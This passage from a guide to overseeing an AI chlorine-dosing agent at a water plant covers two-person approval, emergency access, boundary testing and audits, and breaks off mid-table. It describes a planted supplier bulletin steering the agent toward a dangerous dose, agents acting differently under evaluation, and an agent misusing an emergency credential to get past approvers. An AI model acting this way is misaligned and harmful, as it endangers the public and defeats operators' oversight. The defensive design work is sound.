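Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of them (1%). In 3,296 cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the expected dose. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. Among these 3,563 doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where a value below 1 means fewer errors, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible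 with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

The result was better where policy let nurses choose whether to double-check. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Nurses may have been more attentive when they had chosen to check, but they may also have chosen to check when the ward was quiet. An observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works. But it did show that requiring two checkers rarely produces an independent check. A plant may have the same problem even if its log has two signatures for every change, because Omar could tell Ruth "the storm dose looks fine" before she opens the request.

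Hospitals have also planted errors to see who finds them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid medicines, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and only 55% noticed an incorrect drug. Participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check, and fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step. They found many of the problems without following the procedure, so a written policy requiring a double-check is little evidence of how an error was caught.

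*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses are less likely to double-check properly when they are interrupted, have heavy workloads, work in crowded spaces, lack a second nurse or believe the check is unnecessary. A control room has most of these conditions during a storm. Its advantage over a ward is that the gateway can refuse to act until two people have signed, but the software can't make either of them think about what they are approving.

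### When a second person makes the first less careful

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. The guards may relax because they expect someone else to notice an intruder. Managers may feel safe enough to take more risks. Each extra guard is also another person who might help an attacker.

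The formula can be used to calculate how much less careful two reviewers can become before they do worse than one. Suppose a person who knows that nobody else will check misses 10% of bad changes. If two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the pair does worse than that person once each reviewer misses more than 22%. If their misses are independent, the threshold is about 32%. Nobody has measured how much less careful control-room staff become when they share an approval, so a plant can't assume that its reviewers will stay below either threshold.

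Managers might take more risks by widening the engineered band or giving the agent more tools, because they expect two people to catch any mistake. To prevent this, the water plant's engineers should set the limits on the assumption that the approvers could miss a mistake.

Sagan's point about insiders applies differently here because one dishonest approver cannot authorize a change alone, but adding approvers still increases the risk. Four approvers form six pairs, and twelve form 66. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any given approver's credential in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing at least two is about 0.06% with four approvers and 0.6% with twelve. If the plant required only one approval, stealing any one of four credentials would be enough, and the chance of that is 3.9%. NIST recommends that organizations consider rotating approval duties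 to make collusion harder. The plant can rotate pairs within a short list instead of letting all staff approve changes.

### Why people approve what an agent proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell argues that it leads human reviewers to rubber-stamp the actions of AI agents. He writes that people cannot audit reasoning at machine speed, and proposes that they supervise the rules that govern agents instead of individual transactions. He offers no measurements. His point about speed is convincing for an agent that takes thousands of actions a minute, but reviewers have plenty of time when a dosing agent sends one two-person request a day. Automation bias could still lead them to approve a plausible figure without checking it.

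Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this doesn't prove that the users were careless.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have replaced approval of every step with closer attention to the work as a whole. That is reasonable when they can undo a bad edit, but plant operators cannot undo the release of water from a tank. The figures are also weak evidence of how two plant employees would behave, because they are a company's data about its own product and describe individuals approving actions on their own projects.

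### Keeping approval from becoming a habit

The objection that people will eventually approve everything is serious enough to influence the design. The simplest remedy is to send fewer requests, and the engineered band already prevents most of them. Double-checks in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes each. At that pace, double-checking every hourly proposal would take more than two and a half hours a day. With only one request a day, the approvers also have less reason to expect the next one to be routine.

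The two approvers should have different expertise. Omar knows which pumps are out of service and how the plant behaves in a storm, while Ruth knows how chlorine reacts with muddy water. Their blind spots probably overlap less than those of two shift supervisors, which should lower *r*. But a plant should not choose a less competent approver just to make the two more independent. If Omar misses 10% of bad changes, an accountant misses 50%, and their misses are unrelated, together they let through 5%. Omar and Ruth let through 3.7% even with a correlation of 0.3.

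Ruth and Omar should also judge the request before they discuss it. The gateway can hide Omar's decision until Ruth has entered hers. It can also ask each of them to enter a suitable dose based on the plant's readings before it reveals the agent's figure. If Ruth enters 2.1 and then sees 2.6, she has a reason to investigate, whereas if she saw 2.6 first, she might look only for reasons to accept it. This takes longer than clicking a button, which is another reason to reserve it for a few changes. Discussion is useful after both have answered, because one may know something the other doesn't.

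The screen should make rejection as easy as approval. If rejecting a request requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click, tired staff will tend to approve. The water plant could require one sentence for either decision. Managers also need to accept some mistaken rejections. An operator criticized for delaying a good proposal may hesitate to reject the next bad one.

Finally, the plant can test the approvers with false requests that they should reject. One might propose an obviously excessive dose. Another might propose a plausible dose but cite a flow figure that differs from the one on the operator screen, so that only someone who checked the plant data would notice. The gateway secretly marks each test request and never writes its value to the PLC, even if both people approve it. As soon as they have answered, the gateway notifies them that the request was a test, so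 that nobody acts on the false information by changing the dose from the operator screen. The plant should suspend the tests during a real disturbance.

These cases give approvers a reason to think any request might be wrong, and they provide the only direct measure of how often the plant's own staff miss a bad change. The gateway should let both approvers answer every test, even after one has rejected it, and record their answers separately. If it stored only the final decision, a rejection would not show whether one or both approvers had noticed the problem, and the plant could not estimate *p* or *r*.

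## Working through emergencies and lost connections

A two-person rule will sometimes delay an urgent change. Suppose the chlorine sensor in the water plant's safety system fails at 02:00 and reads far too high. The safety system stops the dosing pump, as designed, but undosed water keeps flowing into the storage tank. Dana, the shift operator, wants to bypass the broken sensor and restart the pump. An intruder who wanted to overdose the town would send the same bypass command, so any control that stops the intruder also delays Dana.

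In the April 2026 zero trust guide, CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because overly strict access controls must not endanger safety or reliability. Owners have to document the procedures before an emergency, and CISA suggests break-glass accounts with short lifetimes and strict auditing. It also calls for a clear way to escalate cases where a security control could interfere with safety or keep the plant from running.

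### Stopping without permission

To reduce this conflict, many designs let anyone on duty move the process to a defined safe state without approval, but require two people to approve leaving that state or disabling a protection. This is because an unnecessary stop usually loses some production, while a wrong restart can injure people. CISA reasons similarly about intrusions. If an intruder has reached the safety network, shutting down can limit the harm to a financial loss, but a compromised engineering workstation that is already disconnected may not justify a shutdown.

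Under this rule, Dana can stop the intake pumps alone at 02:00, so no more undosed water enters the tank. The bypass has to wait for two approvers. The agent should have neither power. If it could stop the intake, text planted in a supplier's bulletin could lead it to cut off the town's water.

The rule works only where stopping is safe, and a waterworks can stop safely only for a while. The tank holds about four hours of treated water. If the town's water towers hold another six, the supply would last until noon. After that, hospitals and fire crews would run short, and falling pressure could draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. Some processes cannot be stopped safely at all. When a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually safer to continue to the next station, and a furnace may need its cooling pumps most when everything else has shut down.

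The plant therefore has to give its safe state a time limit and plan what happens when the limit expires. Here, staff have ten hours to restart treatment or warn the public.

### Finding two approvers in time

Suppose each approver answers in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the plant requires approval from two named people, both answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it puts four people on call and accepts any two, a request fails only when nobody answers (0.1⁴ = 0.0001) or exactly one person does (4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0036), so at least two answer 99.6% of the time.

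| Who may approve | Enough people answer | Failed requests a year, at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two named people | 81% | 69 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10 |
| Any two of four | 99.6% | 1 |
| One of two supervisors and one of two water-quality engineers | 98.0% | 7 |

The last arrangement keeps the mix of expertise that helps two reviewers catch different mistakes. It fails more often than "any two of four", but far less often than requiring two named people.

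These figures assume that each approver's availability is independent of the others', but a storm can block roads and cut off phones for everyone at once. If such an event makes everyone unreachable on 2% of occasions, the chance of reaching any two of four approvers falls to 97.6%. Adding approvers cannot raise it above 98%, so a backup radio would help more than a fifth approver.

Staff can use the radio to call approvers but should not accept approvals over it. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that plants often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once somebody recognizes the caller's voice. Attackers can now clone a voice from a short recording. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organization, one in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted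 deception aimed at site staff.

An approver who has to travel also needs more time. If Omar takes 20 minutes to drive to an approval terminal and 10 minutes to check the request, he uses up the half hour that a request is normally valid. The plant could extend that to an hour at night if the process can wait. It can wait ten hours if the intake is stopped, but while the intake runs at 500 cubic metres an hour, every hour of delay puts another 500 cubic metres of badly dosed water into the tank. A pressure surge could burst a pipe within seconds, before anyone could approve a response, so surge protection has to act automatically.

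### When part of the system fails

CISA and its partners expect an AI system to create new ways for a plant to fail. They want owners to add these failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Their guidance leaves the details to owners, so the responses below are inferred from the water plant's design.

In all four failures described here, the safety system still stops the pump if the chlorine gets too high, because it has its own sensor and wiring. The PLC also keeps dosing at its last setpoint. But neither will detect that the reservoir has turned muddy and the old setpoint is now too low. Whenever the agent's proposals stop, operators have to watch the low-chlorine alarm and test samples by hand.

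**The credential issuer is down.** The agent's certificate remains valid for another 30 to 60 minutes, then the gateway refuses its requests. The gateway's own certificate expires on a similar schedule, so the approval terminals may lose their connection too. Operators set the dose at the operator screen, which should not depend on the same issuer. If engineers made the gateway accept expired certificates, it would also admit a thief with an old certificate and its private key. Before the agent resumes, engineers restore the issuer's server, compare its registration entries with the plant's registry, and have each host prove its identity again. A host that enrolled with a single-use join token may need a new one.

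If a plant rents its model from an outside provider and loses the link to it, the agent should send nothing, rather than repeat its last proposal or switch to a backup model that nobody at the plant has approved. Operators use a printed chart that gives a dose for each combination of flow and water quality. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for falling back to non-AI systems, and the water plant might set its threshold at two missed hourly runs. When the link returns, the agent discards its unfinished work and answers its daily set of test problems before it proposes anything, in case the provider changed the model during the outage.

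This failure is harder to handle in plants that let AI write to their equipment through the cloud, because the link could break halfway through a series of changes. Help Net Security reports that 26% of the operational AI deployments in the SANS survey could write to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could, and owners cannot plan for losing a connection they do not know about.

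**The change gateway fails.** The agent can no longer submit proposals, and nobody should connect it directly to the PLC, even temporarily. Operators make routine changes at the screen. For a dose outside the engineered band, two approvers can sign a paper record and watch one another enter the value. CISA suggests keeping an up-to-date standby that can quickly replace a failed machine, and testing backups regularly. A standby gateway needs the current list of used request numbers, or it might accept an old approval a second time. A month-old backup might also restore the approval rights of somebody who has since left. Before the gateway resumes, engineers correct the list of used request numbers and the list of approvers, cancel all open requests, and count the operators' manual changes toward the 24-hour limit.

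**Only one approver can be reached.** The agent can still propose 2.6 milligrams per litre, but the request waits and eventually expires. In the meantime, one approval is enough to raise the dose from a steady 1.8 to 2.0 and then 2.1, and Dana can stop the intake without approval. When a second approver arrives, the gateway opens a new request, because the old one no longer shows the current setpoint.

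### Break-glass access from request to review

Sometimes the plant can neither wait nor stop. Suppose crews fighting a large fire are draining the towers on the night of the storm, so Dana has to keep the intake running. The muddy water needs 2.6 milligrams per litre, and only Omar answers his phone.

1. Dana writes down the time, the reason and the names of everyone she has tried to reach. Omar agrees with the dose over the phone, which gives her a second opinion but does not count as an approval.
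2. She opens a sealed cabinet in the control room and takes out the smart card for the emergency account. Opening the cabinet alerts Ruth, the plant manager and the security staff.
3. The account works for 30 minutes, and only at the operator screen. It can set the chlorine dose up to the PLC's own cap. It cannot edit controller logic, bypass the safety system or change the agent's permissions.
4. Dana enters 2.6, and a colleague reads the value back to her in case she has typed 6.2. The screen records the session.
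5. The account closes after 30 minutes, but the dose stays at 2.6. Omar and Ruth confirm or change it as soon as both can reach a terminal.
6. On the next working day, somebody who took no part compares the recording with the historian's data. The reviewer asks whether the emergency justified the change and why a second approver was missing. Staff then replace the card's credential and reseal the cabinet.

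The emergency account has to work without SPIRE, the gateway or the business network, because the failure of one of them may be the reason Dana needs it. The locked control room adds some protection, and CISA notes that physical access is a common second factor in OT. Managers should not punish an operator who used the account in good faith and turned out to be wrong, because the next operator may then hesitate while unsafe water leaves the plant.

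### Why the agent must never hold the emergency credential

Break-glass access bypasses the approvers and relies on the judgement of the person using it. The approvers are there to check the agent's judgement. If the dosing agent held the credential, an attacker would only have to plant a convincing report of an emergency in a document the agent reads. Even without an attacker, the agent might treat an unanswered request as an obstacle to its task and use the credential to get past it. The card therefore stays in a physical cabinet, and its credential never appears in a file or tool that the agent can reach. An agent that detects an emergency can sound an alarm.

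An agent without the card can still influence the person who holds it. A malfunctioning agent could send so many requests that the approvers miss an important one, and Dana might then enter the agent's figure under the emergency account. The reviewer should find out who typed the figure and where it came from.

### When the emergency route becomes routine

The clearest warning sign is that staff use the emergency account more often, but how they use it can be more informative. The same operator may open the cabinet for the same job every month, or staff may use the account while two approvers are in the building. Reviews may arrive weeks late with the same sentence pasted into each, and sometimes nobody puts the card back.

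Slow approval is often the reason operators break the glass. CISA warns that temporary privileged access has to arrive promptly, or people will set up unofficial systems to avoid waiting. Based on the staffing table, if one in ten failed requests is urgent enough to justify breaking the glass, a plant with two named approvers would do so about seven times a year, while a plant that accepts any two of four on call would do so about once in seven years. A plant that sees frequent use should therefore check its on-call list before it blames its operators. If the same harmless job keeps recurring, engineers can analyse it and add it to the safe-action catalogue with a lower approval requirement.

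### Two days by hand

All of these fallbacks assume that the PLC and the operator screen still work. In a worse emergency, staff may have to run the plant without them. In a separate 2026 SANS survey of industrial security, only 15% of the 696 practitioners thought they could keep their critical processes running safely by hand for more than 48 hours if the central control systems were unavailable. Another 34% thought they were partly able to, and 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) also gives the 15% and 40% figures, and Claroty, the survey's sponsor, repeats the 40% in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026).

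The answers are self-assessments, so the true share could be higher or lower than 15%. Many of the other 85% were partially capable or unsure, so they would not necessarily fail. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organizations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. This is compatible with the newer figure, because a plan can work for a few hours but fail in an outage that lasts more than a day.

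Security leaders were more confident. Help Net Security reports that all of those who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT, including 62% who expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The leaders were a smaller group answering a different question, so the two results are not directly comparable. But practitioners would operate those controls, and 68% of them said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk.

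In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), the OT Cyber Coalition argued that operational resilience should become a central objective of US policy on AI security. It based the report on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security community.

Running the water plant by hand for 48 hours would mean testing the chlorine perhaps every 30 minutes, or 96 times, and adjusting the pump after any bad result. With two people on each 12-hour shift, the plant needs at least four who can do this, and more if the storm keeps some at home. They also have to know what dose to use when the reservoir is muddy, which is the skill they are most likely to lose if an agent has chosen the dose for two years. CISA and its partners note that keeping people involved in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies. The water plant could switch the agent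 off for a few shifts each month and have the operators work out the dose themselves.

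## Testing the controls

A manual drill shows whether operators can run the water plant without the agent. Staff also have to test the plant's three controls, preferably before they turn on the gateway's write function. If somebody has left the certificate check off, nobody may notice until an unregistered program sends a request.

### Testing the boundary before the agent

Testers could give the dosing agent a thousand realistic tasks and count how often it proposes something dangerous. They could also assume that it will sometimes make dangerous proposals, and check that none reaches the pump. Both tests are useful, but the plant should rely mainly on the second.

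The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They add that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. An agent that passes its tests may still behave differently in operation, either because it recognized the tests or because it reads a document unlike any in them.

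A boundary test avoids this problem by leaving out the model. Testers replace the agent with a stand-in, a simple program that holds valid test credentials and sends the requests listed in the test plan. If the plan calls for 6.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the stand-in requests 6.2 every time. A malfunctioning model, a planted instruction or an intruder on the agent's host could each produce that request, and the gateway has to handle it correctly in all three cases.

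The stand-in tests only the requests that somebody thought to include. To find more, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Engineers take each command and ask what happens if it arrives when it shouldn't, fails to arrive, comes at the wrong time or lasts too long. For the chlorine setpoint, they could test a late command by sending one with an expired approval, and a missing command by checking whether operators can still raise the dose while the gateway is refusing everything.

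Testing the agent itself helps the plant estimate how many bad proposals its approvers will have to catch. The agencies suggest varying the agent's tools, its autonomy, the presence of other agents and the timing of the evaluation, and sampling several responses to the same prompt. If a new model version makes twice as many bad proposals, the approvers have twice as many chances to miss one, even though the gateway works as well as before.

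### Where to run the tests

An ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline, so testers should do as little as possible on the live plant. In their guide to AI in OT, CISA and its partners recommend starting on infrastructure built for testing, where simple tests are quick to repeat. They recommend moving next to realistic systems outside production, including some with real hardware, and only then testing in production. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) also suggest tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an event without touching any equipment.

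| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Missing steps, unclear responsibilities | Whether any software works |
| Simulation with a virtual controller | The gateway's decisions in thousands of cases | Timing and faults of the real PLC |
| Test bench with a spare PLC | How real equipment responds to a command | Forgotten cables and rules in the live network |
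| Live plant, listening only | Traffic that crosses the real boundaries | Whether an unused path is open |
| Live plant, planned outage | Whether the real boundaries block a connection | Behaviour during normal operation |

A small waterworks may not be able to afford a full replica. CISA accepts in its zero trust guide that testing patches outside the operating plant is sometimes too expensive, and advises owners to ask suppliers how they test. The waterworks could build a small test bench from equipment it should own anyway, such as a spare PLC and the standby gateway. The bench needs its own certificate issuer so that no test credential works in the plant. Staff also have to remove the test approvers and test records before the standby gateway goes back into reserve.

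A test bench gradually stops matching the plant as engineers change one and forget to update the other. Before each round of tests, engineers should copy the live firewall rules and gateway settings to the bench and confirm that the two match. They should leave out real passwords and keys. CISA and its partners also advise against exposing production data in test systems.

Listening on the live network carries little risk. CISA describes passive taps that copy traffic without adding load. The water plant could compare that copy with its list of permitted flows and raise an alarm if any machine other than the gateway or an operator screen sent a write command to the dosing PLC. But a month without an alarm doesn't prove that the other paths are closed, because perhaps nobody tried them.

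Some checks therefore have to wait for an outage. Stouffer and colleagues recommend installing security controls on existing systems during a maintenance window and then verifying that they have not degraded the system's performance or safety. For the water plant, that includes checking whether a new firewall delays the operator's commands. An operator with the authority to stop the test at any time should be present.

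### What to test and what counts as a pass

Testers should write down the pass condition for each test before running it, so that nobody can reinterpret a surprising result as a success. In the table, a refusal counts as a pass only if the setpoint stays the same and the log records the reason.

| Control | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A program missing from the registry sends a proposal | Gateway refuses it |
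| Identity | The stand-in presents an expired certificate | Gateway refuses the connection |
| Identity | Staff revoke the agent's access while its certificate is still in date | Gateway refuses the next request |
| Identity | A modified copy of the agent's program asks for the agent's identity | SPIRE issues no certificate |
| Zones | Testers try every path from each zone | Only the seven listed paths respond, and only to the listed traffic |
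| Zones | A test computer in the gateway's place tries to write to an alarm limit | Firewall blocks the command |
| Approval | One person approves twice | Gateway counts one approval and keeps waiting |
| Approval | Dana approves a request that the agent made on her behalf | Gateway does not count her approval |
| Approval | The dose in the record changes after two people sign | Gateway refuses the altered record |
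| Approval | The second approval arrives after the request expires | Gateway refuses the change |
| Approval | A used request arrives again | Gateway refuses it |
| Limits | Several small moves together exceed the 24-hour limit | Gateway asks for a second approver |
| Combined | The stand-in proposes a wrong dose with valid credentials | The dose stays the same, and an investigator finds the source |

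A crashed gateway would seem to pass most of these tests, because it would refuse every request. Testers should therefore pair each refusal with a similar request that should succeed. After testing an expired certificate, for example, they send the same proposal with a current one and check that the gateway accepts it for review. They should also confirm that Dana can stop the intake pumps without approval. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, a copy of the US control catalogue, asks organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when an immediate response is necessary.

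Similarly, if a connection from the business network to the control zone gets no answer during the zone test, the testers can't tell whether the firewall blocked it or the machine at the other end didn't respond. To find out, they can connect a laptop in the control zone that answers every connection and records what reaches it. During the outage, they disconnect the PLC from the network and give the laptop the PLC's address, because a faulty firewall rule might apply only to that address. This lets them test the route to the PLC without sending it any traffic.

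When the testers try all 30 paths between the plant's six zones, only seven should work. Three of those seven pass through data diodes, and the testers also have to check that nothing comes back through them. They should repeat the test from every kind of machine in each zone, since a firewall may treat the dosing agent's host differently from the reporting agent's.

### The combined test

The testers place a marked supplier's bulletin on the bench where the stand-in will read it. The stand-in then proposes 6.2 milligrams per litre. Its identity is valid and it uses a permitted path, so the gateway should require two approvals. Two staff members examine the request and reject it, and the spare PLC stays at 1.8 milligrams per litre.

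If the test ended there, the testers wouldn't know whether the PLC's own cap worked, because the reviewers had already stopped the request. In a second run, the testers tell both reviewers to approve the request, and the PLC should refuse to exceed its cap. In a third, they simulate a high chlorine reading to check that the safety system would stop the pump even if the PLC's cap had failed. Testers can check each later safeguard only by deliberately letting the request past the earlier ones.

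An investigator who knows nothing about the bulletin then receives only the logs kept off the agent's host. From these, the investigator should be able to identify the agent workload and its model version, the person it acted for, the documents it read and the people who rejected the change. CISA and its partners want logs to distinguish AI systems from ordinary users and machines. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

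The logs can show that an agent read the bulletin before it proposed the dose, but not that the bulletin caused the proposal. When testers repeat the exercise with the real agent, they can run it several times with the bulletin and several times without. If the agent proposes the high dose only in the runs with the bulletin, the bulletin is probably the cause.

### How many planted errors are enough

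People are less consistent than a gateway rule, so a single success is weak evidence that they are reliable. The plant can estimate how often approvers miss a bad change by using planted errors, which are false requests that they should reject.

Suppose an approver catches all *n* planted errors. If the approver's true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

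(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An approver with a higher miss rate than this would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Planted errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Approximation, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
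| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The plant therefore needs 59 catches in a row to support a claim that an approver misses fewer than 5% of such errors. With 58, the bound is just above 5%. If the approver misses one, the same claim requires 93 trials. Managers have to fix the number of trials in advance, because an approver who keeps retaking the test will eventually get a perfect run by luck.

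Few plants could collect that much evidence quickly. Suppose the water plant has four approvers, inserts one deliberate error a week and sends each one to two of them. Each approver sees about 26 a year. If an approver catches all 26, the plant could claim only that this approver misses fewer than about 11% of such errors, and reaching 59 would take more than two years. A training session could provide 20 trials in an afternoon, but people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than they would at 03:00, so the plant should report those results separately.

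Measuring a pair of reviewers is even harder. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, with a correlation of 0.3, so 3.7% of bad changes get past both. That is better than the 5% target, but the pair would catch 59 planted errors in a row only about 11% of the time. A facility that treated one joint miss as proof that a pair is unsafe would reject many good pairs.

The correlation is even less certain. Suppose that in 100 trials Omar and Ruth each miss ten errors, and four of those errors are the same. The estimated correlation is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. If they had five misses in common instead of four, it would be 0.44. After a year of weekly tests, the plant will have a better idea of each person's performance than of how independent their judgements are.

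The result applies only to the kinds of error tested, so the plant needs a separate count for each kind. Trials also stop being independent if Omar tells his colleagues what today's false request looked like.

### Where the formula does not apply

The gateway either compares an approval's expiry time with its clock or it doesn't, so if it refuses an expired approval once, it will normally refuse the same approval another 58 times. Under the formula, those 59 refusals would support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, even though the testers would learn almost nothing from the last 58.

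For a fixed rule, testers should vary the conditions instead. They could submit one approval a second before it expires and another a second after, or propose doses of 2.2 and 2.3, on either side of the engineered band's limit. They could repeat the main tests after a restart, on the standby gateway and with two requests arriving together. Repetition helps find faults that depend on timing, because the gateway might handle two simultaneous requests correctly most of the time and occasionally carry out both.

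The formula assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, but an attacker who adapts will look for exceptions. Suppose one in every 1,000 versions of a planted document would lead the agent to propose a dangerous dose. A random sample of 59 versions would miss all the dangerous ones 94% of the time, but an attacker with a copy of the same model could keep trying versions in private until one worked.

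The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend red teaming, in which specialists look for weaknesses as an attacker would. If they find nothing, other specialists, or the same ones with more time, might still find a weakness. A boundary test gives stronger evidence about whether the agent can reach the PLC, because a firewall that blocks every connection from the agent to the PLC does so whatever a malicious document persuades the agent to try.

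### When to test again

A test result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents throughout development and as their models, tools and access to resources change. The plant can save time by deciding in advance which tests to repeat after each type of change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Agent behaviour and the combined test; check that the old version no longer receives an identity |
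| New tool | Agent behaviour, every path from the agent's zone, and a search for extra network connections on the tool's server |
| New permission | The new action, and similar actions that the gateway should still refuse |
| Changed firewall rule | All 30 paths, because the rule may complete a longer route |
| New, moved or departing approver | Approval tests; start a new count of planted errors for a new approver |
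| Gateway update or restoration from backup | The whole test table on the bench |

The plant can automate most of the gateway tests and run them on the bench every night, so an engineer who changes one setting knows by morning whether the change broke another. Without automation, staff may put off useful updates to avoid the testing, or make them without testing.

Some changes may happen without anyone at the plant deciding to make them, such as when an outside provider replaces the model or a switch loses its settings after a power cut. The daily set of dosing problems and the passive network checks can reveal these changes and trigger a retest. The plant also needs a schedule for reviews and tests. CISA recommends reviewing incident response plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year, as well as after events that raise the risk, such as a natural disaster or growing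 international tension.

### What an assessor should examine

A plant's own engineers may overlook a fault because they designed the system. NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) is a standard set of procedures that US federal agencies use to check security controls, and other organizations can adopt it. An online copy, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, lists three methods: examine, interview and test. Assessors apply them to documents, technical safeguards, people and the work people do, such as making backups or practising a contingency plan.

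To assess dual authorization in the water plant, an assessor could examine the list of changes that need two approvals and compare it with the gateway's settings. The assessor could also interview Omar and Ruth separately about what they check before they sign, and test the control by having one person try to approve the same change twice. All three methods matter because the gateway might perfectly enforce a list that omits changes to the agent's tools.

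Some entries require no test. For the identification and authentication policy, a table published by O'Reilly calls only for examining documents and interviewing staff. A plant could meet that entry while its gateway accepted expired certificates, so managers should ask which method the assessor used before they rely on a pass.

Stouffer and colleagues apply these procedures to OT. They want the assessment team to include operators and other OT staff, and to be careful with automated tools that might disturb the plant. Operators know which tests are dangerous, but they may also be judging their own work. The water plant could let the operator on the team stop any test, and have someone from outside decide whether the control passed.

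ISA/IEC 62443 adds a comparison of three security levels for each zone: the level the zone needs, the level its products are capable of and the level the installed system achieves. A supplier's product certification is evidence of what the products are capable of. If the gateway can meet level 3 but an engineer has turned off its certificate checks, the zone does not achieve level 3. The assessor therefore has to inspect the installed settings, along with any extra protection around equipment such as the old Modbus PLC. The assessor should also check that essential functions still work with these protections in place.

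For the water plant, the assessor should see:

- the agent registry, with the results of its last comparison against the running agents
- the current firewall rules, the list of permitted paths and the latest test of all 30
- the list of approvers and the dates on which people joined or left it
- signed change records, including requests that people rejected or allowed to expire
- reviews of every use of the emergency account
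- test plans and raw results, including failures, with the software and model versions tested
- unresolved faults, each with an owner, a repair date and any temporary protection

Repair dates may depend on the next outage, as Stouffer and colleagues acknowledge, but an assessor should ask what protects the plant until then.

The assessor should choose which records to inspect, because staff would naturally offer the tidiest ones. Two searches are needed, since each finds faults that the other misses. The assessor can take ten setpoint changes from the historian and look for the approvals behind them, which would reveal a change that bypassed the gateway. Taking ten approvals and looking for the resulting changes would reveal commands that failed or that the gateway carried out incorrectly.

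### Measures to follow between tests

CISA and its partners recommend setting performance measures for AI systems and reviewing them regularly with operators, suppliers and managers. Four measures are particularly useful for the water plant's controls.

| Measure | How to count it | A misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Good requests that the gateway or an approver rejected | Few refusals because approvers accept everything |
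| Approval time | Time from request to decision, with expired requests counted separately | A fast average that leaves out requests nobody answered |
| Emergency overrides | Each use of the emergency account, with its reason | No overrides because nobody knows how to use the account |
| Planted errors caught | Catches and misses for each approver and kind of error | A high score on obvious errors |

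Wrongful refusals need the most careful interpretation. Suppose the plant handles 365 two-person requests in a year and five are bad. The approvers stop nearly all of the five, but also reject 4% of the 360 good ones, or about 14. Roughly three out of four rejections would then be mistaken, even though the approvers decided about 96% of all requests correctly. CISA and its partners make the related point that owners should compare an AI system's false positives with how often true positives occur.

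The plant should separate the gateway's mistaken rejections from those made by approvers. If the gateway rejects good requests because a clock is wrong, an engineer can fix the clock, but managers should accept some mistaken rejections from approvers.

Managers should also look at approval time alongside the number of planted errors that approvers catch. If the average decision drops from six minutes to one and approvers catch as many planted errors as before, the approval screen may have become easier to use. If they catch fewer, the faster approvals are letting more bad changes through.

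## What deployments and exercises have found

The water plant's managers would learn the most about its controls from their own tests, but a few organizations have published results relevant to the design. The most similar arrangement is at a cloud company, where AI agents help manage network equipment.

### How Microsoft limits its agents

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 agents that work on networks in hundreds of data centres. The paper refers to the operator only as "a major cloud provider", but all six authors work for Microsoft. A wrong setting on one network device can cause an outage across a region, so the provider, like a plant operator, has reason to limit what an agent can change.

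Every request combines the agent's identity with that of the person it acts for, much like the water plant's delegation tokens. It also includes context, such as the incident the agent is working on. The agent can do only what both identities and the context allow. The request then passes through five layers of permission, any of which can block it.

| Layer | Example at Microsoft | Equivalent in the water plant |
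|---|---|---|
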